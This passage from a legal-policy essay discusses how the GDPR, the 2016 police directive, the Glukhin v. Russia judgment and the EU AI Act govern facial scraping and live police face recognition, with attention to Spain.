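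The GDPR already covered face scraping. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each used it to fine Clearview AI, a US company that had collected billions of face images from the internet, €20 million. The company argued that EU law did not apply to it. The Act's explicit ban removes any doubt about whether such scraping is legal, but it doesn't make it easier to enforce penalties against a company in New York. Llaneza said in the 2023 statement that Europe forgets the problem of sanctioning companies that operate from outside the EU.

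Llaneza's view is weakest on the police. The GDPR does not govern criminal investigations. A separate 2016 directive does, and it allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. That standard is demanding, but the directive does not list the offences that qualify or require a judge to approve each search. Police mostly make the first judgement about necessity.

Human rights law offers some protection too. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow police had violated a protester's rights by using face recognition to identify him and then to arrest him in the metro. The case gives Llaneza good evidence that a court can condemn live identification without any law on AI. But the judgment came almost four years after the arrest in 2019. The Act requires a judge to consider each use before the cameras start or, in an emergency, soon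 afterwards. Recital 35 adds that the authorisation must be express and specific to each use, so police can't rely on one general permission for years.

Llaneza could reply that national parliaments were always free to write such safeguards themselves, but Spain's hadn't written comparable ones for live identification. Jiménez López, Planchadell Gargallo and Villacampa Estiarte (2026) analyse both the directive and the Act and still propose an organic law on police biometrics, which suggests that they think neither is enough for Spain.

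A more awkward objection to the Act is that its exceptions may encourage governments to permit live identification by police when they otherwise wouldn't have. The Act doesn't itself authorise any police force to scan a crowd, but it lists the circumstances in which governments can allow it. Spanish police are completely banned from using live identification until a Spanish law creates the exceptions, so passing the bill would loosen the rules on this point.
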